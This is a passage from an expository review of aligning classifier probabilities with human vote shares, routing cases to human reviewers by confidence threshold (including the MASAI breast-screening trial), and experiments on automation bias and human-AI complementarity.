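Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used this task to retrain large vision models. They first adjusted one model's features to match people's choices on pictures of 1,854 objects, including how uncertain those choices were. They then used this "teacher" to label a large number of ImageNet triplets, and trained other models to reproduce its probabilities. The method, a form of distillation, is called AligNet.

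The retraining has to preserve the models' existing abilities. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) notes that simple ways of fitting features to human similarity judgments made models worse at other tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore penalised large changes to the models' weights.

They tested the models on new judgments from 473 people. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original models matched the majority's choice 36% to 57% of the time and the retrained ones 66% to 69%. An individual matched the majority of the others 62% of the time. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) also compares nine AligNet models with their originals, and reports that the originals predicted people's choices 48% of the time on average and the AligNet models 58%.

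Retraining also made the models' uncertainty match people's more closely. Muttenthaler and colleagues used response time to measure how unsure people were, and compared it with the entropy of each model's three probabilities. On the broad comparisons, the rank correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 for the original models and between 0.48 and 0.51 after retraining. The retrained models were also more accurate in 32 of 40 tests of classifying pictures after seeing one example per category. On photographs chosen because models tend to get them wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

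These results are encouraging, but they concern a different kind of uncertainty. Someone may take a long time to decide whether a dog, a fish or a fern is the odd one out, yet have no doubt about what each picture shows. A model that better matches people's response times on this task may still give probabilities for "cat" and "dog" that differ from people's vote shares.

### Whose answers, and what if they are wrong?

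A network trained on vote shares learns the answers of the people who voted. All the CIFAR-10S participants lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that people's sense of similarity may differ between individuals and cultures. Vote shares also don't distinguish people who confidently disagree from people who are undecided, so the network can't learn the difference.

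The network also learns people's accidental errors. If people press a random wrong button 2% of the time, a network that matches their answers as closely as possible will give each of the nine wrong categories a probability of about 0.2%, even for a clear picture. This doesn't change which category comes first, but a car that braked whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeded 0.1% would brake for everything. Asking people for probabilities doesn't remove this problem, since about 7% of people in CIFAR-10S changed which category they rated most likely when they saw the same picture again.

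When nobody in a small group of voters happens to give a rare answer, the network's target probability for it is zero. CIFAR-10S partly avoids this by leaving some probability for categories that people haven't ruled out. Collins and colleagues doubt that this would work with hundreds or thousands of categories, since nobody could go through them all.

Training on vote shares gives networks limited protection against images altered to fool them. When Peterson and colleagues slightly altered pictures using a simple attack, five of their eight networks were more accurate if trained on vote shares rather than hard labels. ResNet preact, for example, got 29% right instead of 17%. A stronger attack, which adjusted the pictures repeatedly, reduced accuracy to 1% for networks trained on vote shares and 0% for those trained on hard labels.

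The most serious limit is that people can be wrong. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the non-experts' votes in Rinner and colleagues' study of skin lesions would give the correct diagnosis an average probability of only 58.6%, however much more information the image contained. Training on biopsy results could do better, but the classifier would no longer learn to predict what people would say.

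Training on people's answers isn't always the best way even to predict those answers. *HumanDec* (2026) compares training on correct labels with training on people's choices, using two pairs of existing models and the noisy photographs in ImageNet-16H. Training on correct labels generally predicted the full set of human responses better, as measured by cross-entropy, but training on people's choices was better at predicting which wrong category someone would pick. The comparison covers only one task and one way of training, but it suggests that people's answers are most useful for learning about their mistakes.

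Predicting those mistakes can be useful in itself. Peterson and colleagues suggest that a driverless car could use such predictions to anticipate what nearby drivers will do.

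## Can a classifier's confidence decide which cases a person sees?

Nobody can check every answer of a system that sorts thousands of images a day. Many organisations therefore let the classifier decide the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a person, a step engineers call deferral. This works only if the classifier's confidence is low in the cases where a person would decide better.

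### When is a review worth its cost?

Suppose a classifier's answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, an error costs $C$ and a review costs $R$. Deciding the case automatically has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$. If the reviewer is always right, sending the case to a person costs $R$. Review is therefore the cheaper option when

$$(1-p)\,C > R, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < 1 - \frac{R}{C}$$

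If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the threshold is $1 - 1/20 = 0.95$. If it costs as much as 100, the threshold is 0.99.

If the reviewer is wrong with probability $r$, a review costs $R + rC$ on average, and the threshold falls to $1 - R/C - r$. With a reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.90. A case at 0.93 is then no longer worth sending, because the review would lower the chance of error only from 7% to 5%.

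The rule depends on the actual chance that an answer is correct, but engineers have only the classifier's confidence. If answers given with a confidence of 0.98 are right 90% of the time, leaving one unreviewed costs twice as much on average as reviewing it, yet the rule never sends these answers to a person. An organisation can avoid this problem by having people review a fixed share of cases, for example the least confident 10%. This requires only that confidence ranks cases correctly by their chance of being right, but nobody then knows how many errors remain in the other 90%.

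In medicine, missing a cancer is usually much worse than a false alarm, so each automatic answer needs its own threshold. Let $p$ now be the probability that a lesion is malignant, and suppose a missed cancer is as bad as 200 reviews and a false alarm is as bad as 5. Automatically answering "benign" is better on average than a review if $p$ is below $1/200 = 0.005$, and answering "malignant" is better if $p$ is above $1 - 1/5 = 0.80$. A person should review the cases between these thresholds.

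Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, start from a review budget instead of costs. They look for the pair of thresholds that gives the best results when people can review only a certain share of cases. In their main simulation, the scores of 10,000 cases cluster near 0 and near 1, with few in the middle. They measure performance with F1, which is

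$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{true positives}}{2 \times \text{true positives} + \text{false positives} + \text{false negatives}}$$

With 20% of cases reviewed, the best possible F1 was about 0.93. From the same distribution of scores, one can calculate that F1 would be about 0.88 with no review, 0.96 with 40% reviewed and 0.98 with 60%, so each further fifth of the cases adds less. The reason is that a review prevents an error with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$. This is 0.5 for a case scored 0.5 but only 0.01 for one scored 0.99, and a sensible policy reviews the most doubtful cases first. (The paper's formal objective counts only true positives, so answering "yes" to every case would maximise it. The F1 results don't have this flaw.)

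Muric and Minton assume that scores are perfectly calibrated and reviewers never err. They applied the method to a real system that judges whether two records describe the same thing, and got an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of cases reviewed. But they didn't know the correct answers for these records, so they calculated F1 from the system's scores. An overconfident classifier would look excellent on this test, because its scores would imply few errors and leave few cases to review.

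### A review of a contested case

Suppose people split 70/30 over an image, and a person reviews only cases where the classifier's confidence is below 0.95. A classifier fitted to majority labels might assign the top label 0.99, so the system would decide automatically. One fitted to vote shares would assign it 0.70, so a person would review the image. The first outcome is common, since most of the human disagreement in CIFAR-10H was about images on which networks' average confidence was above 0.95.

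The review doesn't settle the matter, though. A reviewer drawn from the same population gives the minority answer 30% of the time. If three people review the image and the majority decides, the minority answer still wins with probability

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$$

The result therefore depends partly on who is on duty. The table compares the options, assuming that the classifier's top category is the more popular answer.

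| Who decides | Chance of the minority answer | Chance that another random person agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0% | 70% |
| One reviewer | 30% | 58% |
| Majority of three | 21.6% | 61% |
| Majority of five | 16.3% | 63% |

If the aim is an answer that most people would accept, reviewing this image costs money and makes the result worse. A single reviewer differs from the next person 42% of the time, so the corrected threshold for this image is $1 - 0.05 - 0.42 = 0.53$, and a confidence of 0.70 is high enough to decide automatically. The simple rule sends the image to review only because it assumes a perfect reviewer, which is impossible when people disagree about the answer.

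A panel of three reviewers would disagree about the image 63% of the time. Their disagreement would at least show that the image is contested, which the person affected by the decision may want to know.

It makes sense to send doubtful cases for a better test when that test can establish a fact, as a biopsy or a sharper photograph can. But no test can settle whether bookends are furniture, and on questions like this another reviewer only adds an opinion. The organisation has to decide whose opinion counts, and it can't use a confidence threshold to do so.

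Many medical reviews fall between these cases, because the reviewer sees the same image as everyone else but can order a test. Suppose 30% of doctors would call a lesion malignant. The chance that at least one reviewer calls it malignant is 30% with one doctor, 51% with two and 66% with three. If any such call leads to a biopsy, adding reviewers makes it more likely that the minority view will be tested, but it also leads to more biopsies of harmless lesions. Under majority rule, adding reviewers makes the minority view more likely to be outvoted.

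### Learning when to hold back

A classifier could also abstain when its probabilities differ too much from how people would vote. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) tested this on hate speech and on sentence pairs like those in ChaosNLI. The researchers trained a language model on majority labels and a second component to estimate people's vote shares. The system answered only when the model's probabilities were close enough to the estimated vote shares.

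Few hate-speech datasets have more than five labels per post, so the researchers trained a small network to predict the labels of each annotator who had labelled more than 2,000 posts, and combined the networks' predictions into an estimated vote. For the sentence pairs, they could train directly on ChaosNLI's 100 judgments per item. Compared with abstaining when confidence was low, the method did better on sentence pairs and about as well on hate speech.

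In the 70/30 example, a model that reports 0.99 has a total variation distance of 0.29 from the vote shares, so the system would probably abstain. If the model reports 0.70, the distance is zero and the system would answer, even though people are just as divided. Khurana and colleagues therefore also tested versions that add the entropy of the model's probabilities to the distance. The system also estimates the vote from the main model's internal features, so if those features don't capture what people disagree about, the estimate will probably miss it too.

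Other methods learn when to defer from records of people's past answers. Muric and Minton trace this approach to work by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, who trained the classifier and the deferral rule together. One way to do so is to give the classifier an extra output for "defer". If $s_y$ is the softmax output for the correct label and $s_d$ the output for deferring, the loss on one training image is

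$$L = -\ln s_y - a \ln s_d$$

where $a$ is 1 if the person labelled that image correctly and 0 otherwise. Averaged over many similar images, the loss is lowest when the outputs are proportional to the chance of each label and the chance $q$ that the person is right. The system therefore defers when $q$ is greater than the chance that its own best answer is right.

An ordinary threshold treats two scans with a confidence of 0.6 the same. A learned rule can send one to a specialist if specialists classify 90% of similar scans correctly, and leave the other to the classifier if specialists are right on only half of scans like it. Learning the rule requires people's answers on the training images, and the rule may stop working when the staff change.

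These outputs can also be badly calibrated. With perfect training, $s_d = q/(1+q)$, so engineers can recover $q$, the person's chance of being right, as $s_d/(1-s_d)$. But a real network can output an $s_d$ above 0.5, which would imply a chance greater than 1. Verma and Nalisnick addressed this in 2022 by treating each output as a separate yes-or-no classification. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues proved that finding the best linear classifier and deferral rule together is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method always succeeds. Muric and Minton suggest judging learned rules against the best pair of thresholds, but they don't make the comparison.

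Learning to defer wouldn't send the 70/30 image to a person either. If the training labels are majority labels, the classifier can match nearly all of them on such images, while a person matches 70%. If the labels are individual people's answers, the classifier can match 70% and a person matches 58%. The rule would learn to defer on such images only if the labels came from something like a biopsy and doctors predicted its result better than the classifier did.

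### A trial with 105,934 women

The best field evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one for about every 2,300 extra readings.

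The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether a classifier could be used to select which mammograms get a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the standard procedure or to one supported by Transpara, a commercial system that gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. In the Transpara group, two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

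The score ranks examinations rather than giving a probability of cancer, because the developers set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score. In the trial, 7.2% scored 10.

Radiologists could see the score. For examinations scored 8 or higher, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after reading the images without them. The researchers told them to recall women with scores in the top 1% for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

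Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported what the screening found, using tissue samples as the standard for diagnosing cancer. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

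| | With the risk score | Two radiologists for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 0.88 times that of the standard procedure (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was within the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept, but the trial doesn't show that the new procedure reduces interval cancers.

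Screening found 76 more cancers in the group with the risk score, but, based on the rates, that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). So most of the extra cancers would probably not have been noticed during follow-up if screening had missed them. Finding them early may still help, since most were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

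### What the trial shows about routing by score

Lång and colleagues broke down the cancers by score for the first 39,996 women in the group with the risk score.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The 7% of women who scored 10 had 85% of the cancers that screening found, so the score directed second readings to the right group. But the table can't include cancers that screening missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study, found that the version of Transpara used in the trial gave 87% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, but only 45% of interval cancers. So the score is a much better guide to the cancers that radiologists find than to those they miss. Better routing could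 prevent only some of these misses, because many interval cancers show no clear signs on the earlier mammogram.

The trial also can't separate the effect of routing from that of the other changes. Routing only takes readings away compared with two readings for everyone, so it is unlikely to have raised detection by itself. Radiologists more likely found the extra cancers because of the marks, the visible scores and the instruction to recall the top 1%. Isolating the effect of routing would take a third group, in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the same computer support.

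Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores, hoping to make them more alert to high-risk images and less prone to false alarms on low-risk ones. A displayed score can also mislead, but the radiologists didn't simply follow it, as they recalled only 39% of the women in the top 1%. An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the results from the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how a high score in that study sent a case to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

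In MASAI, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, so the second readings weren't independent. This is normal practice in the region, but it may make a second reader less likely to disagree.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial didn't test automatic decisions, but its figures give an idea of what they would involve. Among women who scored 1 to 7, radiologists found about one cancer per 5,000 readings. At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, that would take about 100 hours. By the threshold rule, a hospital should stop reading these mammograms only if it considers a missed cancer a smaller loss than 100 hours of a radiologist's time.

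In *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, Yao and Chae (2026) discuss a Norwegian proposal that goes further, with radiologists reading only high-risk scans. In a retrospective study of 30,724 examinations, this would have cut human readings by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Because each examination normally has two readers, a 70% cut would leave at least 40% of examinations with no human reader.

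Other hospitals may not get the same results as MASAI, because all its readings took place at one centre, with one make of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists. If a hospital updates its software but keeps its threshold at a score of 10, the update can also change which women get a second reading. The study of Transpara versions found that a newer one gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers scoring 10 did not rise.

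### Sending women for a better test

A second radiologist looks at the same mammogram, while an MRI scan can show tumours that the mammogram doesn't. MRI takes too many resources to offer to everyone (Gudmundsson, 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*), so another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used a classifier to choose women for MRI after a normal mammogram. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports the results, which appeared in the *Lancet* on 30 November.

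The researchers compared MRI with no MRI in 1,315 women whom the software had rated as high-risk. Over 27 months, they counted interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 millimetres and cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes. The rate of these cancers was 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without it. The difference is large, but only about 20 women in total had these cancers if the two groups were similar in size.

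All the women in this comparison had high scores, so it shows that MRI helped them but not whether selecting women by score works better than another method. An earlier trial, DENSE, selected women by breast density and offers a rough comparison. MRI prevented 4.1 interval cancers per 1,000 women in DENSE and 19.4 per 1,000 in ScreenTrustMRI. This suggests that the score is better than density at identifying women who would benefit, although the two trials may have differed in other ways.

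## Does showing people the classifier's confidence improve their decisions?

When a case reaches a person, the system can also show them the classifier's answer and its confidence. People usually do better with this help if the classifier is more accurate than they are. However, they seldom do better than the classifier alone, and they tend to do worse than they would have without help on the cases it gets wrong, which are the cases they are there to catch.

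Researchers call it complementarity when a person and a machine together do better than either alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that beating the unaided person is a weak test, because anyone can pass it by copying a more accurate classifier. It is then unclear why a person should be involved, apart from legal and ethical reasons.

### When a pair can beat both members

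A person and a classifier can do better together than alone only if they make different mistakes. There also has to be a way to tell which is right when they disagree, and the obvious candidate is to compare their confidence.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, collected the ImageNet-16H data to study this. They distorted each of 1,200 photographs at four levels of noise. Each of 145 people sorted 200 of the distorted pictures and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, which gave at least six answers per picture. Five networks, each trained on noisy pictures to four levels, sorted the same pictures. No participant saw a network's answer. The researchers combined the answers afterwards with a statistical model, so the results show how much a pair could gain if someone weighed both answers well.

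In the model, each member of the pair has a score for every category. The scores vary at random, but the right category's score is higher on average, by $a_H$ for the person and $a_M$ for the machine (in units of the random variation). The correlation between the person's and the machine's scores is $\rho_{HM}$. The pair's combined strength is

$$r_{HM} = \sqrt{\frac{a_H^2 + a_M^2 - 2\rho_{HM}\,a_H a_M}{1 - \rho_{HM}^2}}$$

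and for two people it is $r_{HH} = a_H\sqrt{2/(1+\rho_{HH})}$, with a matching formula for two machines. A higher $r$ always means higher accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues count a mixed pair as a success only if $r_{HM}$ is greater than both $r_{HH}$ and $r_{MM}$. This is a demanding test, because a second opinion of any kind usually helps.

The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two networks. A network therefore gives a person more new information than another equally accurate person would. But a person and a network do better than two people or two networks only if their accuracy is similar. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time on a task with two categories. With the correlations that the researchers used for their predictions (0.33, 0.62 and 0.71), the formulas imply that the network must be right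 between about 75% and 88% of the time. Below that range, a second person would be more useful than the network, and above it, a second network would be more useful than the person.

The benefit also shrinks as the classifier's errors become more like the person's. If both are right 80% of the time on a task with two categories, the model gives these results:

| Correlation between their scores | Accuracy of the pair |
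|---|---|
| 0 | 88.3% |
| 0.33 | 84.9% |
| 0.62 | 82.5% |
| 0.9 | 80.6% |

Human-like errors therefore make a classifier less useful as an adviser and harder for people to correct. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that good advice should be as independent of the person's judgment as possible. A system that reports two separate numbers, as in the skin-lesion example, could give such advice and still predict how people would vote.

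Including confidence also improved accuracy. On the noisiest pictures, combining only the person's and the classifier's answers gave an accuracy of 63.6%. Adding the person's confidence raised it to 68.6%, adding the classifier's probabilities instead raised it to 70.7%, and adding both raised it to 72.2%.

### Why a calibrated probability can mislead

Outside such a study, the person usually has to weigh their own judgement against the classifier's prediction without a statistical model. A natural rule is to trust a high probability more than a low one. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that this rule can fail even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated and the person's own judgement is reasonably reliable.

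Calibration is an average over everyone who gets the same classifier probability. A doctor may know things that the classifier has no data on, such as the patient's history. If a calibrated classifier gives a group of patients a 0.5 probability of having a disease, about half of them will have it, but the proportion may be quite different among those who worry the doctor most.

This small example follows the pattern in their proof. A doctor and a classifier judge 600 lesions, and the table shows how many in each group of 100 are malignant. An empty cell means there are no such lesions.

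| Doctor's suspicion | Classifier probability 0.4 | Classifier probability 0.5 | Classifier probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | | |
| Medium | 20 | 80 | |
| High | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated, so 120 of the 300 lesions it gives a probability of 0.4 are malignant. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, since the malignant share rises with it from 20% to 50% to 60%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the doctor and the classifier would each classify 60% of the lesions correctly on their own.

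Together, the doctor and classifier could correctly classify 80% of the lesions by answering "malignant" in the three groups with 80 malignant lesions. But when the classifier probability is 0.5, the doctor would have to answer "malignant" if moderately suspicious and "benign" if very suspicious. Hardly any doctor would do that, or discover that it works. If higher suspicion or probability never makes a doctor less willing to answer "malignant", the doctor can correctly classify at most 70% of the lesions. A similar pattern might occur if a harmless type of lesion looked alarming to doctors and also raised the classifier's output.

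Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a condition that rules out such reversals. If $h$ is the person's confidence that the answer is yes and $b$ is the classifier's probability for yes, then

$$P(\text{yes} \mid h, b) \le P(\text{yes} \mid h', b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

This condition is called human alignment. When it holds, at least one natural rule (one in which more confidence never makes a "yes" less likely) is as good as any rule that uses $h$ and $b$. If the inequality fails by no more than a small amount $\alpha$, the best natural rule loses at most $2.5\alpha$ in accuracy. This guarantees only that a good rule exists, so the person still has to find it.

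One way to align a classifier with a person's confidence is to calibrate it separately for each level of that confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The classifier doesn't have to agree with the person or copy their vote shares. In the example, the corrected classifier would output 0.2 or 0.8 for every lesion, and a doctor who followed it would judge 80% of them correctly. The system would need the doctor's level of suspicion before it displayed a number, and enough past cases at each level.

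### Does alignment help real people?

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked at existing data from 471 people on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities in photographs, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes. Advice improved people's performance on all four, but they did better than the classifier only on the cities task, which had the fewest violations of the alignment condition. This is weak evidence because there were only four tasks and they differ in many other ways, and the researchers ask readers to treat it cautiously.

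*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes an experiment with 703 people. A computer picked one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the picked card and gave their confidence. They then saw a calibrated probability from an AI model and could change their guess. The researchers varied how well the AI's probabilities aligned with participants' own confidence by biasing which 21 cards they saw. People whose first guess was poor switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group.

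That comparison is hard to interpret, because showing people different cards also changes how good their own evidence is. A fourth group gives a cleaner test. It saw cards biased in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers had corrected the AI's probabilities to improve alignment. This group did only about 2 percentage points better than the worst-aligned group. The correction only reduced the largest alignment violation from 0.20 to 0.12, so a more complete one might help more.

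Alignment could also make it easier for people to learn when to trust a classifier. If a person has three levels of confidence and the display has 100 possible values, there may be 300 combinations to learn. With perfect alignment, the person needs only three cut-offs, one for each level of confidence. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, proved that the losses during learning can be much smaller with alignment. They tested this by running learning algorithms on data from earlier experiments, not by watching people learn. The proof also assumes that the learner finds out the right answer after every case, but a doctor who decides against a biopsy often doesn't find out.

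The best way to display confidence may also depend on whether people will always have the classifier's help. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices practised with an AI that was right about 94% of the time, then took a test without it. The researchers showed the same AI's predictions with three different sets of probabilities. They concluded that the probabilities best calibrated to the model are not necessarily the best for teaching people to judge their own uncertainty.

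### How strongly a wrong answer pulls people

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own evidence should lead them to reject it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured something close to it in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, testing 376 volunteers and analysing the results from 343. The volunteers judged whether each of 12 pairs of similar faces showed the same person. Some saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and believed the label came from a computer or from another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels contained no useful information.

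| Label | Different people judged the same | Same person correctly matched | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 75% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 73% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 75% |

To find out whether the labels distracted people from the faces, Howard and colleagues calculated two quantities. With $z$ as the function that converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve,

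$$d' = z(\text{correct matches}) - z(\text{false matches})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{correct matches}) + z(\text{false matches})\right]$$

$d'$ measures how well people tell the two kinds of pair apart, and $c$ measures how much resemblance they require before answering "same". The label made no clear difference to $d'$ (1.24 for "same" and 1.38 for "different", with overlapping margins of error), but $c$ was lower with a "same" label (0.05) than with a "different" label (0.27). People apparently looked at the faces just as carefully with either label, but needed less resemblance to answer "same" when the label was "same".

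The labels had almost the same effect whether people thought a computer or a human had produced them. At least some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow any earlier answer. People also seem to follow earlier answers more when the task is harder. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people relied more on the algorithm's answer when the faces were masked.

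Experiments with radiologists have found much larger effects. Sánchez describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures show how much wrong suggestions can reduce accuracy, but they don't measure how often this happens in a clinic, since few hospitals would use a system that was wrong 30% of the time.

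Experience may protect people from AI errors better in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, including some on which the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without the AI. Each group made only 30 ratings of these scans in each condition, so the lack of change among very experienced readers is uncertain.

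A wrong risk estimate can also change what a doctor decides to do next, even when the doctor has judged the image correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, trainee radiologists put breast images into standard categories of suspicion and then chose what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases where the AI's estimate was wrong but the trainee had chosen the right category, the trainee changed the plan to follow the estimate. A study that recorded only the categories would not have detected these changes.

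### When help improves decisions

AI feedback can raise people's average accuracy even though it makes them worse at catching the AI's errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people interpreting X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If these effects didn't depend on how often the AI was right, feedback would improve average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 26% of the time. For students, whose accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the threshold would be about 42%. Nearly any usable system would exceed these thresholds, so higher average accuracy is weak evidence that people still catch the AI's errors.

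The form of the AI's help can also matter. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on images with and without lesions) was 83.8% for those whose AI gave explanations and 79.1% for those whose AI gave none. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms. These figures imply that radiologists correctly identified about 77% of lesion-free images with explanations and 68% without.

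Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve other professional radiologists' performance on average, although information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own judgment. To see why the second mistake matters, suppose a doctor and a classifier each put the chance of disease at 80%, starting from even odds. The combined chance is 94% if their evidence is independent, but still 80% if both estimates are based on the same shadow on the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case either to a person or to the AI than to a person assisted by the AI.

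People can follow a classifier's wrong answers too often and still give its advice too little weight, because someone who takes the advice only some of the time will accept some of its errors and overrule some of its correct answers. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) observed both in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Their 129 participants matched faces unaided, then saw the answer of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still far below the system's. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 31% to 45% of its initial level, depending on how long people had seen the faces.

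These participants used their own confidence to decide when to switch to the system's answer. When they had disagreed with the system and it was right, they switched roughly 70% of the time if they had been guessing, but only about a quarter of the time if they had been "definitely" sure. Yet their "definitely" answers were right only 73.9% of the time. If their errors were independent of the system's, it would have been right in about 81% of disagreements over those answers. The participants, who knew how accurate the system was, would have scored highest by copying it every time, but then they would never have corrected it. They also could not look at the faces again after seeing its answer, whereas a real checker normally could.

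### Changing what people see

Showing a percentage alongside the system's answer seems to improve people's decisions only a little. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, showed people a face-matching system's answer either alone or with a percentage for how similar the faces were. The percentage raised accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, but only because it helped when the system was right. When the system was wrong, accuracy was slightly lower with the percentage, though not significantly. The percentage was a similarity score, not the probability that the faces matched. The system called a pair a match only when the similarity was at least 60%, so it classed two faces that were "55% similar" as different people.

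Telling people the system's overall accuracy didn't help them much either. In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues described the same system as 95% accurate, as 70% accurate or as having unknown accuracy. Performance did not differ significantly between the three descriptions, and the group's average stayed below the system's accuracy in all of them.

Hiding the score may therefore do little harm. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) imitated a system that the Italian police use, which returns 50 possible matches for a face. Among the 180 participants, average accuracy was about 58% for those who saw similarity percentages, 64% for those who saw none, and 59% for those who saw them but were told to ignore them. These differences were not statistically significant, and each combination of percentage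 condition and page layout had only 20 people, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Seeing several faces at once made a clearer difference. Accuracy was 67% with the fullest layout and 57% when faces appeared one at a time.

Another option is to ask people to commit to an answer before they see the classifier's. This didn't stop Hua and colleagues' participants from adopting the system's errors, although the experiment had no comparison group that saw the system's answer straight away. Its main advantage is preserving an independent judgment. An organisation can then combine the two answers statistically, as Steyvers and colleagues did, or send disagreements to someone else. It also gives the system the confidence rating needed for human-aligned calibration. Ratings given after people see the classifier's answer are less useful for this. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence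 on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms with AI output, and when only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment.

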